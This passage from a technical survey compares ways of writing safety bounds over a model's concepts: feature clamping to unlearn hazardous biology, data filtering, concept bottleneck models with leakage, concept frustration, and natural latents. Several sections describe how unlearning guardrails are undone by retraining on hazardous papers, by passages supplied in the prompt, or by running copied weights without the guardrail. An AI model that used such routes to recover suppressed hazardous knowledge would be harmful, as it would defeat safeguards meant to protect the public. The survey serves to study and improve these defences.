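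Expressed as a rule, this intervention would be "suppress natural selection". The model learned that feature itself, but it is far broader than anything a regulator would want to forbid. A school lesson on evolution would activate it too. Farrell and colleagues checked for side effects using MMLU questions on American history, geography, computer science and human ageing, which were unlikely to detect damage to the model's ability to teach such a lesson.

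To remove more knowledge, the researchers chose features automatically. They compared a collection of papers related to bioweapons with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that were active too often on WikiText (on more than 1% of tokens, for example) and, from the rest, kept those most often active on the papers. Clamping 10 to 20 of these in the newer model gemma-2-2b-it removed about as much knowledge as RMU. It did more damage on the unrelated questions but interfered less with the model's predictions of ordinary web text.

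They also tested whether the directions in the dictionary mattered by clamping a random feature whenever a chosen feature became active. This worked much less well in gemma-2-2b-it, so the chosen directions seemed to carry relevant information. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well, so the dictionary may have served only to detect biology, after which any large disturbance would have spoiled the answer. If so, an auditor who read the labels of the clamped features would have misunderstood how the bound worked in that model.

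### Clamping only when the subject comes up

Farrell and colleagues' clamps act on every token that activates a chosen feature, even if the rest of the text is harmless. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) describes Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which first check whether the whole input is about the forbidden subject.

DSG scores each feature by its average squared strength, on the hazardous papers and on WikiText. It keeps the 5% of features with the highest ratio between the two scores, then picks those that score highest on the papers, usually 10 to 20 of them. For a new input $x$, it computes

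$$\rho(x) = \text{the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active}.$$

If 12 tokens of a 40-token question activate a chosen feature, $\rho = 0.3$. The threshold is the value of $\rho$ that 95% of WikiText passages stay below. DSG clamps all the chosen features on every token when $\rho$ is above the threshold, and otherwise the model runs unchanged.

Muhamed and colleagues tested gemma-2-2b-it on the 522 WMDP-Bio questions and 305 MMLU questions that it originally answered correctly in every order. For each method, they reported the setting that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the MMLU score:

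| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 100% |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% |

DSG scores close to guessing and loses about two of the 305 other questions, both about human ageing, the nearest of the four subjects to biology. A difference of two questions could easily be chance, but the test doesn't cover ordinary biology. WikiText covers every subject, so a threshold that 95% of its passages pass could still block a large share of harmless biology questions.

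One variant of DSG needs no collection of hazardous papers. Muhamed and colleagues searched the published feature labels for "Biology", took the 20 most relevant features and clamped them whenever more than 60% of an input's tokens activated one. This variant also beat RMU and Farrell and colleagues' method, which is good evidence that the labels carry useful information. But a person chose "Biology" as the search term, so the bound is a ban on that subject that uses native features to recognise it.

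### Keeping ordinary biology

CRISP (Concept Removal via Interpretable Sparse Projections) had to pass a harder test. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, contrasted abstracts on expert-level virology with abstracts on general biology, so that the chosen features would separate one kind of biology from another. They then trained the model's weights to keep those features quiet on the virology abstracts and to leave its activations on the others unchanged. They also measured how well each edited model answered MMLU's high-school and college biology questions:

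| Model | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| with RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| with CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, unedited | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% |
| with RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| with CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% |

These percentages are shares of all the test questions, so they can't be compared directly with DSG's. RMU lowered the Llama model's score on ordinary biology by nine points, while CRISP lowered it by less than three. In the Gemma model, RMU removed slightly more hazardous knowledge but again did more damage to ordinary biology. This is the best evidence that a dictionary helps to separate hazardous knowledge from ordinary biology more precisely, though Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method, and no other group has yet confirmed the result by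 repeating the comparison.

CRISP also left the model able to write about biology. Given the opening "Viral replication requires host cells", the Llama model edited with RMU produced broken phrases, while the one edited with CRISP explained how viruses use a cell to make proteins. Even so, the CRISP model's fluency rating on biology fell from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2.

The published labels of the suppressed features would confuse an auditor. Two of the features that CRISP picked in the Gemma model were labelled as being about flowers and a financial crisis. The researchers found that the "flower" feature also responded to viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature to poisoning and terrorism. Either the labels were incomplete or the dictionary had combined unrelated concepts. An auditor who relied on the labels might weaken the bound by deleting both features as mistakes, or might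 keep them without realising that the bound also affects text about flowers.

### Newer methods

Work on dictionary methods in 2026 has used other tests. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIA, which monitors features instead of suppressing them. For each feature, ARIA records how often the feature has been active in the answer so far, its highest strength, and its highest strength in the first 64 tokens. A linear detector combines these numbers into a score, and if the score reaches a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know."

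This makes the bound easier to analyse. If the replacement reveals nothing, hazardous knowledge leaks only when the detector misses a case, and harmless answers get worse only when it raises a false alarm. Li and colleagues prove that the expected leakage is at most the miss rate times the worst possible leak, and they prove a matching result for false alarms. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, ARIA lowered accuracy more than methods that edit weights, including RMU, while keeping the MMLU score within 1% of the original. The models tested had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

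Methods without a dictionary have improved as well. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which apparently needs no dictionary, pushes activations away from the forbidden representations without changing the weights. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. Editing weights seems to reduce the same model's MMLU score more. In *SAUL* (2026), the best such method brought biology and cybersecurity scores down to about the level of guessing, with an MMLU score of 54.2%. Much of the recent progress may therefore come from intervening only when the subject comes up, which doesn't require a dictionary.

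Zehavi and colleagues offer a reason why ordinary dictionaries struggle with narrow targets. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts, and $E_j$ is the average squared size of concept $j$'s contribution. If the dictionary captures a fraction $C_j$ of that contribution, its reconstruction error is

$$\sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j).$$

Training therefore rewards the dictionary for capturing what is large, even if it is unimportant. In one layer of a Qwen model, the main background directions carried 329 times as much of this energy as the main directions left over for the target knowledge, so capturing an extra 0.3% of the background reduces the error as much as capturing the whole target. The paper's remedy, SCALPEL, rewrites each target text in several ways and trains part of the dictionary to respond similarly to all versions and differently to ordinary text. It did much better than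 standard dictionaries at making models forget invented authors, and was competitive with RMU. Like the contrast behind CRISP, it works by giving the dictionary's designers more control over what the features mean.

All these results come from fairly weak models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four larger open models scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP-Bio. A model that knows more biology may be able to reconstruct a suppressed fact from other facts, and the experiments on small models can't rule this out.

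### Leaving the subject out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues pursued the same aim with a bound written entirely in human categories. They used their keyword filter to remove hazardous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Filtering removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training. Running the filter, including the classifier that reviewed some of its choices, took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

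RMU and the dictionary methods define their target with the same hazardous papers that supplied the filter's keywords. People had already sorted those papers by subject. The dictionary methods select native features that separate the hazardous papers from the others, so what is forbidden still depends on how people categorized the papers.

Filtering did well on coverage. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking, a relative of RMU, trains small additions to the weights until hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. It suppressed hazardous knowledge somewhat better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. It also stopped models from using a hazardous passage supplied in the prompt, which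 filtering can't do.

Filtering's great advantage is that it resists retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted recovering the knowledge. Circuit breaking failed much sooner, and even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text undid it. No defence stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and put the relevant passage in the prompt. Teaching models false biology was meant to go further than filtering, but it failed and often raised their scores on questions about hazardous biology.

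Muhamed and colleagues tried a different attack, training models on the WMDP-Bio questions themselves for ten rounds. RMU's effect quickly disappeared. A model with DSG running during both the retraining and the test scored near chance for about seven rounds. But that result assumes the attacker rents the model through a company that keeps the guardrail switched on. DSG and ARIA leave the knowledge in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them. CRISP does change the weights, but Ashuach and colleagues leave open how well it resists deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge.

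A dictionary bound is easier to change, because a company can switch it off for a virologist it trusts or quickly add a feature, whereas a filtered model needs new training before it can learn what the filter removed. To get around this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material. Filtering looks clearly stronger for a model whose weights will be public. For one kept on a company's servers, the choice depends more on how much ordinary biology each method damages, and no experiment has compared the two methods on the same model.

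### Whether a network has one vocabulary

A bound in native features would be easier to defend if there were one correct list of them. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training sparse autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then matched features one-to-one between autoencoders, choosing the pairs that made the directions most similar overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

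On a small model, Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30%. Even with nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in just one. Many of the unmatched features were understandable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the second dictionary had no good match for it.

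If a guardrail suppressed twenty typical features, about six of them would have counterparts in a second dictionary as large as the one for Llama. A regulator who approved "suppress these twenty features" would therefore be approving a rule for only one dictionary. A new guardrail built from the second dictionary might block the same questions just as well, but someone would have to audit it from scratch. We can't tell from the published results how often this would happen, because DSG, CRISP and much of Farrell and colleagues' work relied on Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained from a single random starting point.

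How much the dictionaries disagree depends on their design. Dictionaries that penalise the sum of the features' strengths agreed more than those that allow a fixed number of active features, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. Agreement also increased with longer training but was lower for larger dictionaries. More data may help only to a limited extent, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a dictionary's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

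A larger dictionary may also replace one feature with several more specific ones. Leask and colleagues (2025), whose work Paulo and Belrose discuss, also showed that a second autoencoder can break a dictionary's features down further, so the features aren't basic units. A developer might find one feature for viruses in a small dictionary and a dozen for families of viruses in a large one, and nothing in the network determines which list the bound should use.

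A more dangerous problem for a safety bound is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. A dictionary may have a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for "lion". Using both on the word "lion" incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$, as with the two axes earlier. If the "lion" feature's direction includes the part for the letter L, that feature can represent the word by itself, with a penalty of only $\lambda$. The general feature, labelled "starts with L", then does not activate on "lion", an exception that nobody would guess from the label.

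If a bound clamps a feature labelled "dangerous pathogens" but the most discussed pathogen has its own feature, the general feature might not activate for that pathogen, where the bound matters most. Developers can look for such gaps by testing the feature on a long list of pathogens, but they will find only the gaps for pathogens they think to include. A dictionary might also make the opposite error and combine, in one feature, a hazardous technique and the harmless laboratory work that always accompanies it in print. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

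### Matching the features to an ontology people wrote

If dictionary features correspond to concepts, they should show when two descriptions mean the same thing. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025) tested this with formal ontologies, which are lists of classes and relations that people write for computers. The ontologies came from a collection of 16 about academic conferences. Human experts had already matched 174 pairs of classes, such as the "Author" classes in two ontologies.

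The researchers turned each class into a short text, fed it to Gemma 2 2B and recorded which dictionary features activated. They then checked whether matched classes activated more similar features than unmatched ones. In English the correlation was only 0.09 for brief descriptions and 0.18 for longer ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they translated the texts into French or Chinese, kept only the features that were active in both English and the translation, and averaged their strengths, the correlation rose to between 0.20 and 0.39.

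So the features carry some of the meaning that people put into the ontology, mixed with a lot of information about grammar and wording. The feature labels didn't help in finding that meaning. For one version of "Author", three features remained after the averaging, and their labels mentioned the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the letter N. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the clumsy texts, one of which began "Author is a SubClassOf some writes Contribution", and the collection was also small.

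### Probes, replies and repairs

A developer who already knows what to forbid could skip the dictionary and train a probe on the model's raw activations. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes beat probes built on dictionary features at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and the team made dictionaries a lower research priority. ARIA is a probe built on dictionary features, so the result applies to it. Li and colleagues mainly compare ARIA with methods that edit weights, and those comparisons can't show whether a probe on raw activations would have done just as well.

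One reply is that a dictionary was the wrong tool for this job. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), who recommend in their title using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and not to act on known ones. Hazardous biology is a known concept, with thousands of labelled papers. Paulo and Belrose's own results led them to a compatible view, that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

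Other researchers are trying to fix the dictionaries. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activations by itself, so that general features are kept alongside specific ones. Archetypal autoencoders, designed for image models, tie each feature to a mixture of real data points so that separate training runs learn more similar features. The hackathon project *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) trained dictionaries on biology to examine how models refuse dangerous requests.

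Li and colleagues' investigation of ARIA fits the role that Peng and colleagues recommend. ARIA made a few mistakes on material it was supposed to leave alone, so the researchers checked which dictionary features had triggered it. Some of the features seemed to reflect the style of the answers in the training examples rather than the knowledge to be removed. Nobody had labelled style, and the detector's error rate alone would have given a developer no reason to suspect it.

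## Concept lists that leave something out: bottleneck models and concept frustration

Rules over labelled concepts or dictionary features cover only part of what a network computes, and the rest can still affect its answer. Concept bottleneck models are designed to prevent this by scoring a fixed list of named concepts and then computing the answer from those scores alone. A model that identifies birds might score "yellow legs" and "blue wings" before answering "barn swallow". If nothing else can influence the answer, a safety bound written over the list covers everything that can affect it.

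### From scores to an answer

A concept encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into a score for each concept, usually between 0 and 1. A label predictor $f$ turns the scores into an answer:

$$\hat y = f(g(x)).$$

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. The original version must be trained on images for which people have recorded the right answer and the concepts present. People can also correct a score while the model runs. A radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can set "bone spurs" to 1, and the label predictor recalculates its answer.

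The label predictor is often a weighted sum, so each concept contributes its score times its weight. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows a skin lesion that the model misclassified as a basal cell carcinoma because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero corrected the diagnosis. Similarly, if a diagnosis must not depend on the patient's age and the list contains "elderly", a developer could enforce that bound by setting the concept's weight to zero.

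The list also has to contain whatever the right answer depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives the condition as

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Once we know the concepts $C$, the input $X$ should reveal almost nothing more about the right answer $Y$. A list without "scales" fails this condition if the task is to recognise reptiles. Real lists usually fail it too, Espinosa Zarlenga argues, because labelling many concepts on every image is expensive and nobody knows in advance which ones a task will need.

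### Taking the list from the model

Some developers save labour by having a language model write the concept list, but its suggestions may not suit the images. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among the suggestions for photographs of skin lesions. Their own method, M-CBM, draws its concepts from a network that already does the task well.

They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and discard the features that hardly affect its predictions. They have GPT-4.1 name each remaining feature from ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. They forbid class names such as "barn swallow", because the concepts are meant to explain how the network chooses a class. After merging near-identical descriptions, they have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images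 and train a new concept encoder on those marks. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the longest list.

The researchers could have used the dictionary features themselves as the bottleneck, but they treat each feature's name as only a hypothesis about what it represents. Training on GPT-4.1's marks should make the scores match the names more closely. However, the finished concepts are no longer strictly native features, because GPT-4.1's marks determine what counts as an example of each candidate the network supplies.

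| | Birds | Skin lesions | Everyday images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 200 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Concepts in M-CBM's list | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Accuracy of the original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM (list from a language model) | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too costly to run |
| LF-CBM (list from a language model) | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

M-CBM beat the other bottleneck models on all three tasks but did worse than the original networks. None of the other models' concept lists came from human experts, so the comparison doesn't show how M-CBM would do against a list written by dermatologists.

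The bottleneck models in the table were all held to the same explanation length. On average, five concepts had to account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), a news article about the work, describes this as a limit of five concepts per prediction, but an individual prediction can draw on more. An auditor who read only the top five could therefore miss a forbidden concept that made a small contribution.

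Concept names can also be misleading. For one common kind of mole, the list included terms for skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around the mole led GPT-4.1 to overinterpret the images. An auditor worried about racial bias would have good reason to forbid those concepts, but couldn't tell from their names whether forbidding them would remove any bias.

### When the scores carry something else

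Even if the answer depends only on the listed scores, the scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that improves its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

Suppose a company forbids its hiring model to use an applicant's sex. The model's list contains "management experience" but not sex, and training produces these scores:

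| Applicant | Has management experience? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Yes | 0.9 |
| Woman | Yes | 0.8 |
| Man | No | 0.2 |
| Woman | No | 0.1 |

An inspector who counts any score above 0.5 as "yes" will find no mistakes. But if the label predictor accepts applicants who score above 0.85, it accepts every experienced man and rejects every experienced woman. Sex is still not on the list, so the company's bound appears to hold.

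Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$ and $\hat C_i$ for the model's score. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes leakage about another concept from leakage about the answer:

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

In the hiring example, if the four groups are equally large, knowing an applicant's true experience doesn't help predict their sex, but the score is enough to determine it with certainty.

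One way to test for leakage is to replace the concept names with random words and train the model again. De Santis and colleagues did this with the bird photographs. With random words, the original version of VLG-CBM came close to the unrestricted network's accuracy while using only one or two of them per prediction. It marked each concept as present only in images of the species it had assigned that concept to, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the species. The table above uses a version without this flaw. With M-CBM, real concepts did better than random words when three to five concepts explained most of a prediction. With ten or more, the two did about equally well.

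Long lists leak easily because the label predictor can combine scores to recover the original activations. Suppose a network has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two meaningless concepts with scores $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$. Half the sum of the scores is $a_1$, and half their difference is $a_2$. The label predictor can therefore use everything the network computed, whatever the concepts are called. Limiting each explanation to a few concepts makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

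*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes scores for both kinds of leakage, calculated by comparing the model's concept predictions with the true labels. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports such scores for four designs. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.0523 for leakage about the answer, while the ECBM design scored 0.0017. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A regulator who required a low leakage score could therefore approve a model that doesn't base its answers on its concepts. Calculating these scores also requires true labels, which aren't included in a concept list taken from a network.

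Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers are wrong to try to eliminate leakage. If a list lacks "scales", a model without leakage may be unable to recognise reptiles. In tests on bird photographs, designs that limited leakage lost more accuracy when the list was incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training a model to answer well when people have supplied the true value of every concept. Some leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign, can then improve accuracy without making people's corrections less useful.

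That trade is reasonable for a tool that helps a radiologist, but whether it is acceptable in a safety bound depends on the rule. "Stop if the image shows a weapon" requires only an accurate score for weapons. For "Do not let sex affect the decision", every other score must be free of information about sex, so the leakage that improves accuracy may be what the rule forbids. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that networks may exploit misleading correlations, but treats this as a problem for neural networks in general and doesn't try to show that leaky models are safe from it.

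### A language model with known and discovered concepts

The company Guide Labs has applied a similar idea to a language model with eight billion parameters. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the design splits the model's internal representation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = h_{\text{known}} + h_{\text{discovered}} + h_{\text{residual}}.$$

The known part covers about 33,000 concepts that the model learns from labels. The discovered part covers about 100,000 more that it forms by itself in training. The residual contains whatever remains. So about a quarter of the concepts start out with a human name.

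The concepts affect the model's output through a weighted sum, so a developer can calculate each one's contribution and change it without retraining. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes tracing a harmful output, such as instructions for explosive devices, to the concepts behind it and then suppressing them. The company produced these figures and demonstrations itself. A bound over the known concepts would not cover the discovered ones or the residual. Guide Labs trains the model to send information through concepts, but an auditor would still need to know how much the residual contributes to the outputs the bound forbids.

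A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training activations to match labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The weighted sum partly answers this objection, because changing a concept's contribution changes the output. But that doesn't show that the number labelled with a concept's name represents only that concept.

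Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* argues against analysing a model only after training, because there is no single correct way to divide its activations. Building a division into the model from the start fixes which concepts it has, but these may not be the ones a regulator needs.

### Concept frustration

A contradiction between familiar concepts can be a sign that the list is missing a concept. Suppose that in one city, colder days have more ice and icier days have more accidents, yet colder days have fewer accidents. Reasoning from cold to ice to accidents would wrongly predict more accidents on colder days. Adding a fourth concept, traffic, resolves the contradiction, because people stay at home on the coldest days. Among days with equal traffic, the colder ones have more accidents.

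Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, turn this idea into a measurement. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, diving into the ocean shortens both, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

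To look for such cases, the researchers compare two listed concepts, $r$ and $l$, with a feature $j$ from a sparse autoencoder. Let $Z_{rl}$ be the similarity between the two concepts, and $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ their similarities to the feature. The three are frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \ne \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj}).$$

For the traveller, the distances to the poles oppose each other, so $Z_{rl}$ is negative. Depth opposes both distances, so the product on the right is positive and the two sides have opposite signs.

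The usual measure of similarity, the cosine between two directions, counts every activation equally, including those that have nothing to do with the task. Parisini and colleagues instead train a small unrestricted network on the task. For each example $a$, they calculate the gradient $g(a)$, which gives the effect on the network's output of a slight change in each activation. They then compute

$$\bar F = \text{average of } p(1-p)\,g(a)\,g(a)^{\top}$$

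over examples where the network's predicted probability $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so that its answer could easily change. The task-aligned similarity of directions $u$ and $v$ is

$$\frac{u^{\top}\bar F v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\bar F u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\bar F v}}.$$

Suppose there are three activations and the task depends equally on the first two but not on the third, so that $\bar F$ ignores the third. Two listed concepts have the directions (1, 2, 3) and (1, −2, 3), and a dictionary feature has the direction (1, 0, 0):

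| Measure | Between the two concepts | Between each concept and the feature | Product | Frustrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.07 | No |
| Task-aligned | −0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Yes |

The two concepts are similar by the ordinary measure because both have a large third number. Without that number, they are opposed, but the feature is still similar to both.

This works only if the gradient varies between examples. If it always pointed the same way, every task-aligned similarity would be 1 or −1, and the signs could never disagree. A purely linear comparison network has the same gradient everywhere, so it would never reveal frustration.

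For each pair of listed concepts, the researchers record the largest absolute product among the frustrating features, or zero if there are none. The model's frustration score is the average of these values over all pairs.

### The experiments

Parisini and colleagues first simulated the traveller's problem 50 times on a flat Earth and 50 times on a round one. The task was to judge whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. The task-aligned score averaged 0.198 on the round Earth and 0.126 on the flat one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.006$). The ordinary measure didn't distinguish the two. But the researchers tried several ranges for the predicted probability and kept the one with the strongest effect, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. The flat Earth also averaged 0.126 even though they expected no concept frustration there, so a score above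 zero doesn't prove a concept is missing.

They then created 600 artificial datasets with 50 concepts each. The bottleneck model's list contained 10 to 40 of these concepts. The bottleneck models averaged 78.3% accuracy when the hidden concepts were unrelated to the listed ones, 71.8% when they reinforced the relations among the listed ones, and 69.9% when they contradicted those relations. Unrestricted networks scored about 94% in all three cases. The frustration score was lowest for unrelated concepts and highest for contradictory ones.

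For these datasets, the researchers also derived the best accuracy that any rule over the listed concepts could reach. The right answer depends on whether a weighted sum of all the concepts, plus some noise, is positive. If $S$ is the part of that sum's variance that the listed concepts can predict and $U$ is the rest, the limit is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\sqrt{\frac{S}{U}}.$$

The limit is 75% when $S = U$ and about 67% when $U$ is three times as large as $S$. If the answer is whether a case is dangerous, no choice of weights or thresholds will make a bound over that list more accurate than this limit.

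The last tests used 28,000 news headlines, which the model had to classify as sarcastic or not, and 887 photographs of gulls and terns. For each task, the researchers trained one model with two listed concepts and another with a third concept added:

| | Sarcastic headlines | Gulls and terns |
|---|---|---|
| Listed concepts | Positive sentiment, negative sentiment | White upperparts, gull-like shape |
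| Added concept | Strength of sentiment | Solid wing pattern |
| Frustration before and after | 0.045 → 0.005 | 0.068 → 0.006 |
| Accuracy before and after | 72.8% → 80.5% | 63.9% → 75.5% |

Adding the third concept greatly reduced the average frustration, but the evidence is thin. Each comparison uses ten overlapping splits of the data and barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.0488$), while the improvements in accuracy don't pass it. The researchers also chose the missing concept because it formed a frustrated triple with the other two, so these tests don't show that the method could find a concept nobody had thought of.

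### Finding out what is missing

A concept list can be incomplete without causing frustration. On the flat Earth, depth affects the distance to the treasure but is unrelated to the distances to the poles, so leaving it out creates no contradiction between them. Comparing the bottleneck model with an unrestricted network can reveal such a gap. In the flat-Earth simulations, the unrestricted network scored 87.6% and the bottleneck model 81.1%, although some of the difference could come from the bottleneck model's simpler formula.

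Neither test gives the missing concept a name. The frustration method points to a numbered dictionary feature, which someone still has to interpret. Misleading labels and disagreement between dictionaries make this difficult, as they do for the biology guardrails.

Not knowing which concept is missing matters more for a safety bound than for a model that only has to be accurate. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's hiring model relies on something besides the listed qualifications. It could be sex, accent or a legitimate skill that the developers forgot to include. The company should forbid the use of sex or accent but add a legitimate skill to the list, and the frustration score doesn't identify which of these the model is using. Until someone identifies the concept, the company can reject the model or have people review its decisions, but it can't write a rule that forbids or allows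 that concept.

### Checking relations between concepts

A list can contain the right concepts while the network relates them in an unexpected way. In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) extract a hierarchy of classes from networks that process both images and text. They feed in descriptions such as "a photo of a cat", group the classes with the most similar activations, and then group those groups. To name each group, they search existing ontologies for the concept whose activations are closest to it. People can then compare this hierarchy with one they trust.

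A network might separate frogs from cats, dogs and horses because frogs are amphibians, or it might group the animals by the usual background in their photos. A bound that applied to all "mammals" could fail badly in a network that grouped by background. With ten common classes of animals and vehicles, Keser and colleagues' measure of agreement with human categories was 92% for a large network and 46% for a smaller one, though the large network also had better-worded descriptions. The method starts with classes that people supply, so it can show that the network has put a class in an unexpected group, but not that a class is missing from the list.

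## Natural latents: when two vocabularies must share a concept

A concept list can leave out something that a network relies on, and people may have no word for it. How often this happens depends on whether capable learners tend to settle on the same concepts. John Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the idea that an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. For example, a pedestrian needs to know a car's position and speed but can ignore the movements of its pistons. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same ones.

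If the hypothesis is true, people can usually translate a safety bound from one ontology into another. A developer could expect a network to have some counterpart of "diamond", and an auditor could expect to find a meaning for most native features. If the hypothesis is false, some bounds may have no faithful translation.

Everyday evidence favours the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly picked out the concept before they hear the word. Neural networks also seem to contain many features that people recognise, and separately trained networks seem to develop similar ones. This evidence doesn't guarantee that any particular concept will carry over, but Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when it must.

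### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice draws a picture of random green and purple lines and sends only the green lines to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses this example to show what it means for a summary to contain everything two things share and nothing else. The summary here is the green lines, which anyone can read off either picture. Once we know them, Alice's purple lines don't help us predict Bob's.

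A latent variable, or latent for short, is a quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, such as the two pictures. A latent $M$ mediates between them if they are independent given $M$:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid m) = P(x_1 \mid m)\,P(x_2 \mid m).$$

A latent $R$ is redundant if each part is enough to determine it:

$$R = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent both mediates and is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a container. The temperature mediates because, once we know it, learning the exact motions of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about those in a distant region. It is redundant because a thermometer gives the same temperature anywhere in the gas.

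### Why one latent determines the other

If a person's concept $R$ is redundant across two parts and an AI's latents $M$ mediate between those parts, then $M$ determines $R$. To see why, suppose $R$ has only two values, "yes" and "no", and let $p$ be the probability that the first part gives "yes" for a fixed value of $M$. The two parts always give the same answer, so the second part also gives "yes" with probability $p$. But mediation makes the two answers independent given $M$, so they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability must be zero, so $p$ is 0 or 1, and each value of $M$ goes with exactly one value of $R$.

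This applies to both translations that a safety bound needs. Specification requires the person's concept to be redundant and the AI's latents to mediate, while audit requires the AI's latent to be redundant and the person's concepts to mediate. If both sides use natural latents over the same two parts, each can work out the other's latents exactly.

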